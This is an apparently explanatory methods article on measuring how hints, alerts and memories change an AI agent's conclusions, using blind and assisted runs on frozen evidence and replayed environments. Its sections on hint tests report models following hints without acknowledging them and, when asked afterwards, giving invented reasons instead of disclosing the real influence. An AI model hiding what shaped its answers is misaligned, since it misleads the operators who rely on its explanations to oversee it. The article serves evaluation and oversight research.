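# Measuring whether assistance changes an AI agent's conclusions: blind and assisted analysis of frozen evidence

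## Why an assisted run cannot show what the assistance did

Blind and assisted analysis measures whether help given to an AI agent changes what the agent concludes. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, usually by calling tools such as a log search or a database query, and ends with a conclusion. The people who run agents often give them assistance, such as a hint, an alert from another system, a retrieved document, a stored memory, or an extra tool. The method is to store the evidence for a question unchanged, run the agent on it with and without the assistance, and compare the conclusions.

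In an invented example, an agent can search a stored set of logs from a company's server. At two in the morning, an account that normally runs backups logged in from an unfamiliar address and copied many files. The agent must choose among four conclusions: stolen credentials, a misconfigured job, a software fault, or undetermined. Before it starts, a detection system sends it an alert that reads "stolen credentials". The agent runs some searches and answers "stolen credentials".

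The alert may have caused that answer, and without it the agent would have settled on something else, say, the misconfigured job. The agent may have used the alert but had enough in the logs to reach the same answer without it. Or it may have ignored the alert. The searches and the final answer can look identical in all three cases. The agent's stated reasons may not show which of these happened either. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier experiments that hints can change a model's answer without being acknowledged in its reasoning.

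### Two possible conclusions, one of them visible

Statisticians handle this problem with potential outcomes, a notation that *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* traces to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. For a single case, meaning one question and the evidence that bears on it, Y(1) is the conclusion the agent reaches with the assistance and Y(0) is the conclusion it reaches without it. The effect of the assistance is the difference between the two. An assisted run reveals only Y(1), and an unassisted run reveals only Y(0).

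*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. In one of the paper's examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so her test score under the standard programme can never be observed. In another, a light switch, the problem hardly seems to exist, because anyone can flick the switch and look.

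The two cases differ because two assumptions are plausible for the switch but untenable for the child. Holland calls them temporal stability (the response does not depend on when the trial takes place) and causal transience (the first trial does not change the response in the second). A human analyst who has read the alert is like the child, because she still knows what it said when she analyzes the evidence again.

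A software agent is much more like the switch, because its operator can discard the run, restore the starting point and begin again. If the reset is complete, the second run contains no trace of the first. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that reconstructs the exact state from which an agent made a decision (instructions, tool descriptions, message history), changes one thing and lets the agent continue.

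Unlike the light, the agent does not respond the same way every time. Language models usually pick each word by a random draw from a set of probabilities. Shah points out that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way providers batch requests. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did reproduce its output exactly. For most agents, then, a single rerun without the alert shows one of the conclusions the agent might reach blind, and many reruns give an estimate of how often it reaches each one.

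### The arms

An arm is a set of runs made under one condition. All arms use frozen evidence, which is stored so that every run starts from exactly the same material.

- In the blind arm the agent gets the frozen evidence without the assistance.
- In the assisted arm it gets the same evidence with the assistance.
- In the neutral arm a message of the same form and length, but with no useful content, replaces the assistance.
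- In the false-hint arm the assistance points to a wrong conclusion.

For the server logs, a neutral message could be a notice, formatted like an alert, that the monitoring service has finished its hourly check. If the credentials really were stolen, a false hint could be an alert that reads "misconfigured job".

Published studies of agents compare similar sets of runs under other names. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, compares runs with no added message, runs with a message aimed at a suspected obstacle, and runs with a placebo of the same number of bytes and lines. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) compares runs in which the agent has only the information a test allows, runs that add a source with the correct answer, and runs that add a matching source with a wrong answer. The paper warns against treating the wrong-answer runs as if they added no information.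 A wrong answer can itself do harm, so the gap between the correct-hint and false-hint runs mixes the benefit of one hint with the harm of the other. Only a blind arm shows what the agent concludes without either hint.

The assisted arm also needs an exact text, because an alert about stolen credentials can be worded in many ways and a model may respond differently to each. A measured effect is the effect of the particular alert used, as worded. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that, because responses can vary with wording, a question about a variable's effect on a model's output has no definite answer until someone fixes the wording, shows that the effect is stable across wordings, or sets out conditions under which an average over wordings is meaningful.

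### The effect on a case and the average effect

Suppose the agent works through the server case a great many times in both arms, with these invented results:

| Conclusion | Blind arm | Assisted arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 45% | 80% | +35 points |
| Misconfigured job | 35% | 10% | −25 points |
| Software fault | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Undetermined | 15% | 5% | −10 points |

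The effect of the assistance on case i, for a conclusion k, is the difference between two probabilities:

δᵢ = Pr[Yᵢ(1) = k] − Pr[Yᵢ(0) = k]

For "stolen credentials" the difference is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. This treats cause and effect as probabilistic, as epidemiologists usually do. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* illustrates this with the claim that without an umbrella I would have been more likely to get wet, which is weaker than the claim that I would certainly have got wet.

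The table cannot show what a particular assisted run, such as one that ended in "stolen credentials", would have concluded without the alert, even if we have its transcript. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary sampling leaves this counterfactual open, because different random mechanisms can produce the same probabilities and still imply different outcomes for an individual run.

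Suppose each run draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the assisted agent answers "stolen credentials" whenever u is below 0.80. The blind agent must give that answer 45% of the time, which it could do by giving it whenever u is below 0.45 or whenever u is above 0.55. Both rules reproduce the table. But an assisted run with u = 0.30 would have reached the same answer blind under the first rule and not under the second. Running both arms with the same random seed does not solve this, because a longer prompt or a different first word means the later draws no longer correspond between the arms. Some methods reconstruct the missing output, but their answers depend on assuming one particular sampling mechanism. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator, while *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the random draws from the finished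 text.

The two arms do set limits, though. Fu and colleagues prove that if an outcome has probability p₁ with an intervention and a lower probability p₀ without it, then at least a share (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the assisted runs with that outcome would not have had it otherwise. Some runs gain the outcome through the intervention and some may lose it. The gains minus the losses equal p₁ − p₀, and the losses cannot be negative, so the gains are at least p₁ − p₀. In the server case, the minimum share is 0.35/0.80, or about 44% of the "stolen credentials" answers. The first toy rule gives exactly this share. The second gives 0.55/0.80, or about 69%, which is the largest share consistent with the table because only 55% of blind runs end in any other answer. So the alert caused between about 44% and 69% of those answers, and more runs of the same kind will not narrow the range.

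An agent can also use assistance without its conclusion changing. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a model answers correctly 25% of the time by itself and follows a correct hint 80% of the time, independently of whether it would have been right anyway. With the hint, it succeeds in 85% of runs. It follows the hint in 80% of runs, but the hint changes the outcome in only 60%, because in 20% the model follows the hint and would have answered correctly anyway. Likewise, in the server case, an alert that the agent used but didn't need and an alert that it ignored both leave the conclusion unchanged, so comparing the arms does not distinguish them.

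Over a collection of N cases the average effect is the plain mean:

Δ = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N) / N

The conclusion k may differ from case to case, and what the average means depends on how k is chosen. If k is always the conclusion that the assistance names, Δ measures how strongly the assistance moves the agent toward that conclusion. If k is always the correct conclusion, Δ measures how much the assistance helps the agent reach it.

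An alert that adds 35 points in one case and subtracts 35 in another has an average effect of zero, so the average can mislead about individual cases. Holland remarks that when effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about. In a practical example from *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model reviewed some of an agent's proposed tool calls, with a coin toss deciding whether each call was reviewed. The paper defines the effect much as above, as a difference in expected outcomes from the same history. In one test, on a simulated phone, reviewing all calls to do with time and calculations raised the agent's score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). The estimate for one of those tools, which builds timestamps, was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The study looked at dozens of such groups without correcting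 for the number of comparisons, so the timestamp result is worth following up but not settled.

### Three substitutes that fail

The accuracy of the assisted runs alone can't show whether the assistance helped, though it is the most common substitute for paying to run every case both blind and assisted. Suppose the agent is right in 85% of the cases that come with an alert. If it would have been right in 85% of them blind, the alerts made no difference to its accuracy. If it would have been right in 60%, they raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points, and if 92%, they lowered it by 7.

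*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a real benchmark close to the server example. It replayed four days of recorded company logs and gave agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time. For each alert, the agent searched the logs around it and then dismissed it or passed it to a human analyst. Five standard agent designs had F1 scores (a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms) between 0.371 and 0.744, and the paper's own design reached 0.958. Since all the designs faced the same alerts, the scores are a fair comparison of designs. They don't show how the alerts affected the agents' judgement, because every run included an alert. The study did not aim to measure that effect, but a reader could easily take a high score as proof that the alerts help.

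Another substitute is to compare cases that came with an alert against cases that did not. Here the trouble is that alerts do not fall on cases at random. For an effect that is the same in every case, Holland shows that the raw gap between the two groups is a sum of two parts:

raw gap = true effect + (blind result on alerted cases − blind result on unalerted cases)

Suppose the detection system fires mostly on blatant intrusions. Working blind, the agent gets 80% of those cases right and 55% of the rest, and an alert adds 5 points. Comparing cases with and without alerts then gives 85% against 55%, so a gain of 5 points looks like a gain of 30. The same comparison can also understate the gain. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of AI systems that control physical machines, uses a warning signal to hand some steps to a stronger model, and observes that the steps it selects are harder on average. If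 alerts fall on hard cases, where the agent would be right 50% of the time without them, against 70% elsewhere, a true gain of 10 points looks like a loss of 10.

The groups may even contain different kinds of events. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones, while 433 of the 1,022 benign alerts were successful logins to a mail server. Comparing cases by which rule fired would mean comparing an attacker's scans with people logging in to their email. Randomly assigning the alerts would make the term in brackets zero on average. Frozen evidence removes the term more directly, since the same cases go into both arms.

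People also compare results from before the assistance arrived with results from after. This assumes temporal stability, meaning that results would have stayed the same without the assistance, which rarely holds for an agent in daily use. If accuracy was 62% in May and 74% in June, and the alerts went live on June 1, the 12-point rise may come from the alerts, but it may also come from a new model version, a change in the log format, or a month with easier incidents.

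In a small-scale version of the same comparison, the agent first gives its conclusion without the alert, then sees the alert in the same conversation and answers again. The evidence and the model stay the same, but causal transience fails because the agent can still see its first answer when it gives the second. A second look can also change an answer without any new assistance. Tsegai and colleagues tested a design in which the agent reviews its own decision before finalising it. The review corrected 16 wrong decisions and turned 79 right ones into errors. Another design, in which the agent writes itself checking questions and answers them, corrected 25 wrong decisions and turned 132 right ones into errors. If an alert had arrived between the two answers, it would have been natural to attribute all of these changes to it.

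## Whether agents report that a hint influenced them

A blind arm at least doubles the number of runs. The alternative that takes the least work is to look for the effect in the assisted runs alone, either by reading the agent's reasoning or by asking the agent whether the alert influenced it. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer, and anyone who stores it can search it for mentions of the alert with almost no effort.

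Testing this alternative requires a blind arm, because we can check whether a model reported a hint's influence only if we know that the hint changed its answer. The models in the experiments below answered questions without tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

### The hint test

The usual version of the test comes from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

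1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The experimenter keeps the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. For those cases, a judge (usually another language model) reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

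Step 1 is a blind arm with one run per case, and step 2 is a false-hint arm. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, define three rates for experiments of this kind:

- The flip rate is the share of hinted runs whose answer differs from the answer without the hint.
- Hint adherence is the share of hinted runs that end in the hinted option, whatever the model would have answered otherwise.
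- The acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that refer to the hint. Afolabi and colleagues calculate it over all hinted runs, whereas Chen and colleagues and Young count only the runs that moved to the hinted option.

Some of the answers kept in step 3 would have moved anyway, because models vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues estimate how many from the moves to options that nobody hinted at. Take the questions where the model did not already choose the hinted option. Let p be the share on which its answer moved to that option, and q the share on which it moved to some other one. With n options, n − 2 of them are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If chance moves land evenly, a share q/(n − 2) moved to the hinted option by chance, and the fraction of kept cases that the hint really caused is

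α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

They then divide the acknowledgment rate by α, because a model shouldn't be expected to acknowledge a hint that had no effect, and cap the result at 100%. Suppose 100 answers to four-option questions include 30 that change to the hinted option and 6 that change to one of the other two. Those two options gain an average of 3 answers each, so chance accounts for about 3 of the 30 and α is 0.9. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of the 30, the raw rate is 40% and the corrected rate is about 44%.

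The formula assumes that an answer that changes by chance is equally likely to become any of the other options. This assumption fails when the hint is correct. A correct hint can only change an answer that was wrong, and a model that retries a question it got wrong is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. The formula therefore underestimates how many answers would have changed to the hinted one by chance.

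### Mentions in the reasoning and in the answer

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39% of the time. Young found higher rates, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. In the 10,276 runs where the answer changed to the hinted option, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

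How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when it claimed that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation. The second hint is much like the assistance an agent gets from a stored memory of an earlier conclusion.

Far fewer of these acknowledgments reached the user. With a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. So anyone looking for an alert's influence should store the agent's reasoning as well as its final report.

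Measured acknowledgment rates also depend heavily on the classifier. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A set of text patterns gave a rate of 74.4%, the patterns plus a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and a single stricter judge gave 69.7%. The patterns detect any mention of the hint, while the stricter judge had to decide whether the answer depended on it. For the professor hints, the patterns plus the panel gave 97.3% and the stricter judge gave 53.9%. The tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the classifiers differed on whether the answer relied on his opinion. One of the twelve tested models ranked first by the patterns plus the panel and seventh by the stricter judge.

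Comparing the blind and assisted arms avoids this dispute when agents choose their conclusion from a fixed list, because checking whether two answers match requires no interpretation.

### Hints to right and wrong answers

Afolabi and colleagues gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question under three conditions: with no hint, with a line stating that the correct option was the answer, and with the same line naming a wrong option.

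| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Right hint: adherence | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Right hint: flip rate | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Right hint: acknowledged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong hint: adherence | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong hint: flip rate | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Wrong hint: acknowledged | 0% | 51% | 0% |

When the hint pointed to the right answer, Claude chose that answer on all 100 questions, but it had chosen the same answer without the hint on 89 of them. Someone who saw only the hinted runs would credit the hint with all 100 answers, although it changed only 11. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, adherence and the flip rate were nearly equal, because the models seldom chose that answer without the hint.

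Claude followed the wrong hint in 41 of the 51 runs where it mentioned the hint and in 39 of the 49 where it didn't. Both rates are about 80%, so a reader could not have told from Claude's explanations which answers had followed the hint. A hint changed most of ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers, but neither model ever mentioned it. The method may account for some of these omissions, because the prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning and the automatic search matched only phrases containing the word "hint".

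Newer models also respond differently to right and wrong hints. A July 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' test covered thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All of them followed some incorrect hints, but they generally followed correct hints more often. The replication left out questions where the model had already chosen the hinted option, so the difference does not come from questions the model had already answered correctly. Models may be able to check a hint against the question, which would make them more likely to follow a correct one. But the estimates for correct hints are noisy because they use only questions the model first got wrong, in some cases fewer than twenty.

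All thirty models were also less likely to acknowledge a hint they had followed when it was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from the judge's standard, which required the answer to depend on the hint. This is hard to establish when sound reasoning leads to the same answer, and counting any mention of the hint instead reduced the gap to about 21 points. Part also came from questions the models could sometimes answer without the hint. Removing every question that a model got right at least once in five attempts without the hint left a gap of 19 points. For many of the newest models, the judge had only a summary of the reasoning because their developers do not release the full text.

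Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results suggest that the influence of assistance is least likely to appear in an agent's reasoning when the assistance is correct, as people usually expect it to be when they give an agent an alert or a document.

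### Asking the agent afterwards

An operator could also ask the agent directly whether a hint influenced it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by placing hints inside the model's own reasoning. They asked for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on topics where one item almost always appears. Without a hint, three open models included that item in over 99% of lists.

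The experimenters then wrote the start of the model's reasoning, including a reason to leave the item out, and let the model continue. In the plausible version, the reason was, for instance, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. In the extreme version, it was a hatred of humans. Afterwards they asked why Einstein was missing, and counted an answer as disclosure if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

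| Model and hint | Lists that still named the item | Answers that disclosed the reason | Highest possible rate among lists without the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% | 16.5% |

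The last column corrects for a flaw in the design. The experimenters asked the follow-up question in all 30,000 hinted runs, including those where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. Dividing the disclosure rate by the share of runs that left the item out gives the highest rate the data allow, since it assumes every disclosure came from one of those runs. The correction makes little difference for the extreme hints, but it could nearly double DeepSeek-R1's rate for the plausible ones.

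When the models did not disclose the real reason, they often gave another, such as wanting to cover several fields of science, which an operator could easily believe. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though. In the sample conversations that Hao and colleagues published, the opening instructions tell the model that its reasoning is private and that the user cannot see it without permission. This gives the model some grounds for not repeating that reasoning to the user.

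Whether a model reports a hint also depends on where the hint appears. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 left Abraham Lincoln off a list of important presidents. It said the user had told it to leave him out when the hint was in the user's message, but made up a historical criterion when the same hint was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). An agent may receive an alert in a user message and a stored memory in the system prompt, so testing whether it reports hints in one would not cover the other.

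### What silence and mentions are worth as evidence

A hint that the reasoning never mentions can still work through that reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two routes by recombining prompts and reasoning. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model writes without the hint and cₕ the reasoning it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

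direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the model is given the original question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote with the hint present. When the hint was attributed to a professor, that reasoning alone shifted the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models and on all three question sets, even though it did not mention the professor. In the server example, an agent that has seen the alert might dwell on the unfamiliar address and pass quickly over the job's schedule. Every sentence of its reasoning could be accurate and relevant even though the alert determined which facts it weighed.

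Zaman and Srivastava conclude that when a model doesn't mention a hint, its account of its reasoning is often incomplete rather than false. When they sampled many responses to the same hinted question, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 responses nearly 90% of the time. For small models, taking more samples hardly raised the mention rate when the hint was a line of metadata or a mark beside an option. The automatic judge used to detect mentions found only 31% of the real ones, so some responses counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

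A model can also mention a hint that did not change its answer. It can work out the answer, notice that the hint agrees, and say so at the end. The operator wants to know how often a mentioned hint changed the answer, but the hint test cannot measure this because step 3 discards every case where the answer stayed the same. The test estimates only how often a model mentions a hint that did change its answer.

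An agent may mention a hint in most of the cases where it changed the conclusion, yet most of its mentions may come from cases where the hint changed nothing. Suppose an alert changes the agent's conclusion in 30 of 100 cases, and the agent mentions the alert in 80% of those and in 60% of the rest. It then mentions the alert in 24 cases where the conclusion changed and 42 where it did not. The agent would score 80% on the hint test, but only 36% of its mentions would correspond to a changed conclusion. The alert also changed the conclusion in 6 of the 34 cases where the agent did not mention it.

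### What the reasoning adds to a blind arm

Once the operator has measured the effect by comparison with a blind arm, the agent's reasoning can help explain it. If the assisted runs reach "stolen credentials" more often, their text and tool calls may show that the agent went to the login records first, or that it stopped searching once it found something that fitted the alert. The operator can test these hypotheses with further runs, for example by requiring the agent to check the job's schedule before it concludes. Where the operator controls the model's reasoning, as with open models, they can estimate how much of the effect passes through the reasoning text by giving a run the assisted reasoning without the alert.

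The reasoning can also help when the arms agree, by distinguishing an alert that the agent used but did not need from one it ignored. If the agent tests the alert against the logs and rejects it, that is good evidence that it took the alert into account, but reasoning that never mentions the alert is much weaker evidence that the agent ignored it.

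## Freezing the evidence and restoring the agent's starting point

A blind arm is a fair comparison only if it starts from the same material as the assisted arm, but live systems usually change between runs. In the server example, the company may lock the account, delete old logs or reschedule the backup job. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) lists other obstacles to repeating a run: the model's random sampling, changes in the outside services the agent calls, headers that content delivery networks add to responses, and noise in the environment where the agent runs.

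Freezing removes most of these differences. An operator can freeze a fixed packet of evidence, a snapshot that the agent can search, or the whole state of a task already under way. The choice affects how much the operator has to store and determines which effect of the assistance the comparison measures.

### Packets, snapshots and mid-task states

A fixed packet is a set of evidence that the operator puts directly into the prompt. For the server case, it might contain forty log lines, the backup schedule and the account's login history. The agent reads the packet and answers without using tools. The operator must store the exact text, including its order and layout, because a model may respond differently to the same facts in a different arrangement. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, which tested language models on failures in cloud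 systems. They listed the warning signs both chronologically and by component, and described the system both in bulleted lists and in JSON, a structured data format.

Someone also has to decide what goes into the packet. To make the logs fit, Riddell and colleagues kept error messages and rare messages, but only the first message in each large group of repeats. This kind of selection happens before either arm begins, so neither the blind nor the assisted agent can recover a dropped line.

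A queryable snapshot is a stored copy of files or databases that the agent searches with its tools. The operator must also store the tools and the clock setting. If the agent requests the last hour of logs, the tool must count back from the night of the incident, not from today. The search engine's index should also be stored, because a rebuilt index may rank the same documents differently. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes BrowseComp-Plus, a research-agent benchmark with a fixed document collection and an offline search engine. In the paper, agents also search the same collection with ordinary command-line tools and no index. An agent may find different things in the two set-ups even though the documents are identical.

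A mid-task state is useful when the agent has done some work before the assistance arrives, or when the agent can change its surroundings. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines this state as a record and a world. The record is everything the agent has in front of it, including the task, its past actions and the responses it received. The world is what those actions produced, such as files and database rows. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) adds the state of the running program, which includes open connections and the position of any random number generator.

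If the alert arrives after the server agent has run ten searches and suspended the account, the frozen state must include the searches and their results, the suspended account, and anything still running.

The operator should freeze the state just before the alert arrives, because deleting the alert from the agent's history later does not undo anything the agent has already done in response. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing the history while the world stays fixed measures only a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of what the agent sees, given the world as it stands. To measure the total effect, the operator must branch off before the event or change the history and the world together. Editing only the history can also make it conflict with the world, which harmed agents in some of the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues.

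| Kind of freezing | What the operator stores | What the agent still does | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed packet | Exact text, order and layout of the evidence | Reads and concludes | How the assistance changes the reading of this evidence |
| Queryable snapshot | Files or databases, tools, search index, clock | Chooses queries, reads and concludes | Changes in gathering and reading together |
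| Mid-task state | The agent's history, files and databases, running programs, clock, random number state | Everything from that point on | All later changes, including actions that alter the environment |

All three also require a record of the model version, system prompt, tool descriptions, sampling settings and step limit. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) shows why the model version needs to be checked for every call. Its set-up could switch to another hosted model when a provider's quota ran out, so it logged which model answered each scored call. Without such a log, a switch halfway through the assisted arm could be mistaken for an effect of the assistance.

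Even the same setting in every arm can affect the arms differently. In one experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, every run was limited to 24 steps, and the share of runs that used all 24 ranged from 60% in one arm to 80% in another. Some of the difference between those arms could therefore come from runs that the limit cut short.

### Reading the evidence and gathering it

An alert can change an agent's conclusion by changing how it reads the evidence or which evidence it gathers. For example, an alert may make an unfamiliar address look more suspicious, or lead an agent that expects stolen credentials to open the login records first and never look at the backup schedule. Only the reading can change when the agent receives a fixed packet, but both can change when it starts from a snapshot, so comparing the blind and assisted arms then gives their combined effect.

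The operator can separate them by crossing the hint with the evidence:

1. Run the agent on the snapshot without the hint and save what its tools return.
2. Run it again with the hint and save what its tools return.
3. Turn each set of results into a fixed packet.
4. Give each packet to fresh runs, some with the hint and some without.

Zaman and Srivastava recombined prompts and reasoning in much the same way. Here, the packets should leave out the reasoning from the first runs because it could reveal the hint in a run that is supposed to lack it. The search queries can also reveal the hint if the agent typed "stolen credentials" into them.

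Suppose the runs in step 4 reach the correct conclusion at these invented rates:

| | Evidence gathered without the hint | Evidence gathered with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint while reading | 50% | 62% |
| Hint while reading | 58% | 66% |

The total effect is 66 − 50 = 16 percentage points. To split it, we can start from the cell with no hint at all and change one thing at a time. If we change the evidence first, accuracy rises from 50% to 62%, and adding the hint then raises it to 66%, which attributes 12 points to gathering and 4 to reading. If we add the hint first, accuracy rises from 50% to 58%, and changing the evidence then raises it to 66%, which attributes 8 points to each.

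The two splits differ because the effects interact. Showing the hint adds 8 points when the agent has the ordinary evidence but only 4 when it has the hint-guided evidence:

interaction = (66 − 62) − (58 − 50) = −4 points

We would expect a negative interaction if the hint and the evidence it leads to are partly substitutes. In the server case, the alert might lead the agent to discover that the same address had logged in to three other accounts. An agent that already has this fact hardly needs the alert. The interaction could also be positive, for instance if the agent needed the alert to make sense of an obscure log entry that only a hint-guided search would find.

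Shah uses the Shapley value for a similar problem, dividing responsibility for a failure among several steps of a run. The Shapley value averages each step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be added. Here there are only two orders, so gathering gets (12 + 8)/2 = 10 points and reading gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6. These add up to 16, but averaging hides the interaction, so a report should give all four rates.

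The practical decision often determines which split to use. If the operator wants the alert to guide the search but wants to hide it from the agent that writes the conclusion, the relevant gain is 12 points. If the search will follow the alert anyway and the operator is deciding whether the agent should also see it when writing the conclusion, the relevant gain is 4 points.

The hint's measured effect also depends heavily on what is frozen. With these numbers, an experiment would correctly find that the hint adds 8 points if it used a packet of ordinary evidence, 4 points if it used a packet of hint-guided evidence, and 16 points if it used a snapshot.

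An agent given a packet cannot follow up on something it notices, which is a weakness of the crossing. The operator can check whether this matters by comparing accuracy in the 50% and 66% cells with that of the original blind and assisted runs on the snapshot. If they differ noticeably, turning the search results into packets has itself changed the agent's performance. The operator should also build packets from many runs in each arm, since two runs with the same instructions may gather different evidence.

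### Frozen telemetry from failed cloud systems

In root-cause diagnosis, for example, engineers search for the fault behind a system failure using telemetry (the logs, performance measurements and request traces that the system produces). Once they have repaired the fault, nobody can query the broken system again, so an experiment on the incident needs a stored copy of the telemetry.

The 48,000 runs by Riddell and colleagues cover two of the kinds of freezing. In one workflow, the model received all the warning signs and a system description at once and answered in a single pass. In two others, it could also explore the system through tools, either one step at a time or by following a plan it made first. The tools were deliberately narrow and deterministic, so the same call always returned the same result. An operator could add a hint to both kinds of workflow on the same incidents and compare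 how much it changed the conclusions with and without the tools.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) confirms that the fault is present in a real cluster of machines, then builds a snapshot by running twelve diagnostic tools and storing their responses. When an agent later makes a matching call, it receives the stored response. A table of queries and responses is enough because the tools only inspect the system, so the answer to a query does not depend on earlier queries.

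A query that the table's stored responses don't cover gets an error or an empty result, and an agent could easily mistake an empty result for evidence. In the server case, it could conclude that there were no other logins from the address, which would be an important finding, when in fact nobody had saved the records of them. The safest response to an uncovered query is a message saying that the archive does not contain the data.

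Gaps in the archive's coverage can also bias the comparison. Suppose the alert leads assisted runs to query the login records, which the archive holds in full, while half the queries in blind runs are for network traffic that nobody stored. The blind arm will do worse, partly because of the missing data. The operator should therefore count the queries in each arm that the archive can't answer, and extend the archive if the counts differ much.

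*OpenResearcher* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for document search: when a run fails, the agent may have searched badly or the evidence may have been missing. To reduce it, the developers first searched the live web for documents that support each answer, using the question and the known answer together as the query. They then mixed these documents with 15 million ordinary web pages. They froze this collection and let a working search engine answer the agent's queries, because an agent can phrase a search in too many ways for a table of stored responses to cover.

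### Why recorded responses run out

The transcript of an earlier run is a poor substitute for the snapshot because it only contains responses to the tool calls that the earlier agent made. Suppose that agent searched the login records and then listed the copied files. A second agent, running without the alert, searches the login records and then asks for the backup schedule. The transcript has no response to that request, so if the replay returns the next recorded response, the agent gets a list of files instead of the schedule.

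*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon this happens in systems that switch between a cheap and an expensive model during a task. Researchers often evaluate these systems by stitching together recorded runs. Gonuguntla stopped an agent's runs 30% or 70% of the way through fixing software bugs, rebuilt the environment, and let either the same model or the other one continue.

After an early switch to the other model, the first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases. On average, only 3–8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference, and replaying the rest would have meant judging them in a situation that never arose. Later switches left 34–39% of the recording usable.

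The same-model runs are more relevant to a blind arm because nothing about the agent had changed. Even at temperature 0, their usable share ranged from 27% to 86%. The larger model departed from its recording in about half of the runs and the smaller one in more than 90%. Gonuguntla attributes the difference to how the two models were compressed and served. The experiment used only two fairly small models and 30 tasks per set of runs, and a hint may disturb an agent less than a change of model does. But even unchanged agents departed from their recordings too often for a transcript to replace a working environment.

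*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a safer way to use recordings. Before the point of intervention, the replay returns a recorded result only if the agent's call strictly matches the recorded call, and it stops at any mismatch. From the intervention onward, the model and its tools run live. This reconstructs the starting point without assuming what would have happened next, as long as the operator also resets or restores any outside systems the agent had interacted with.

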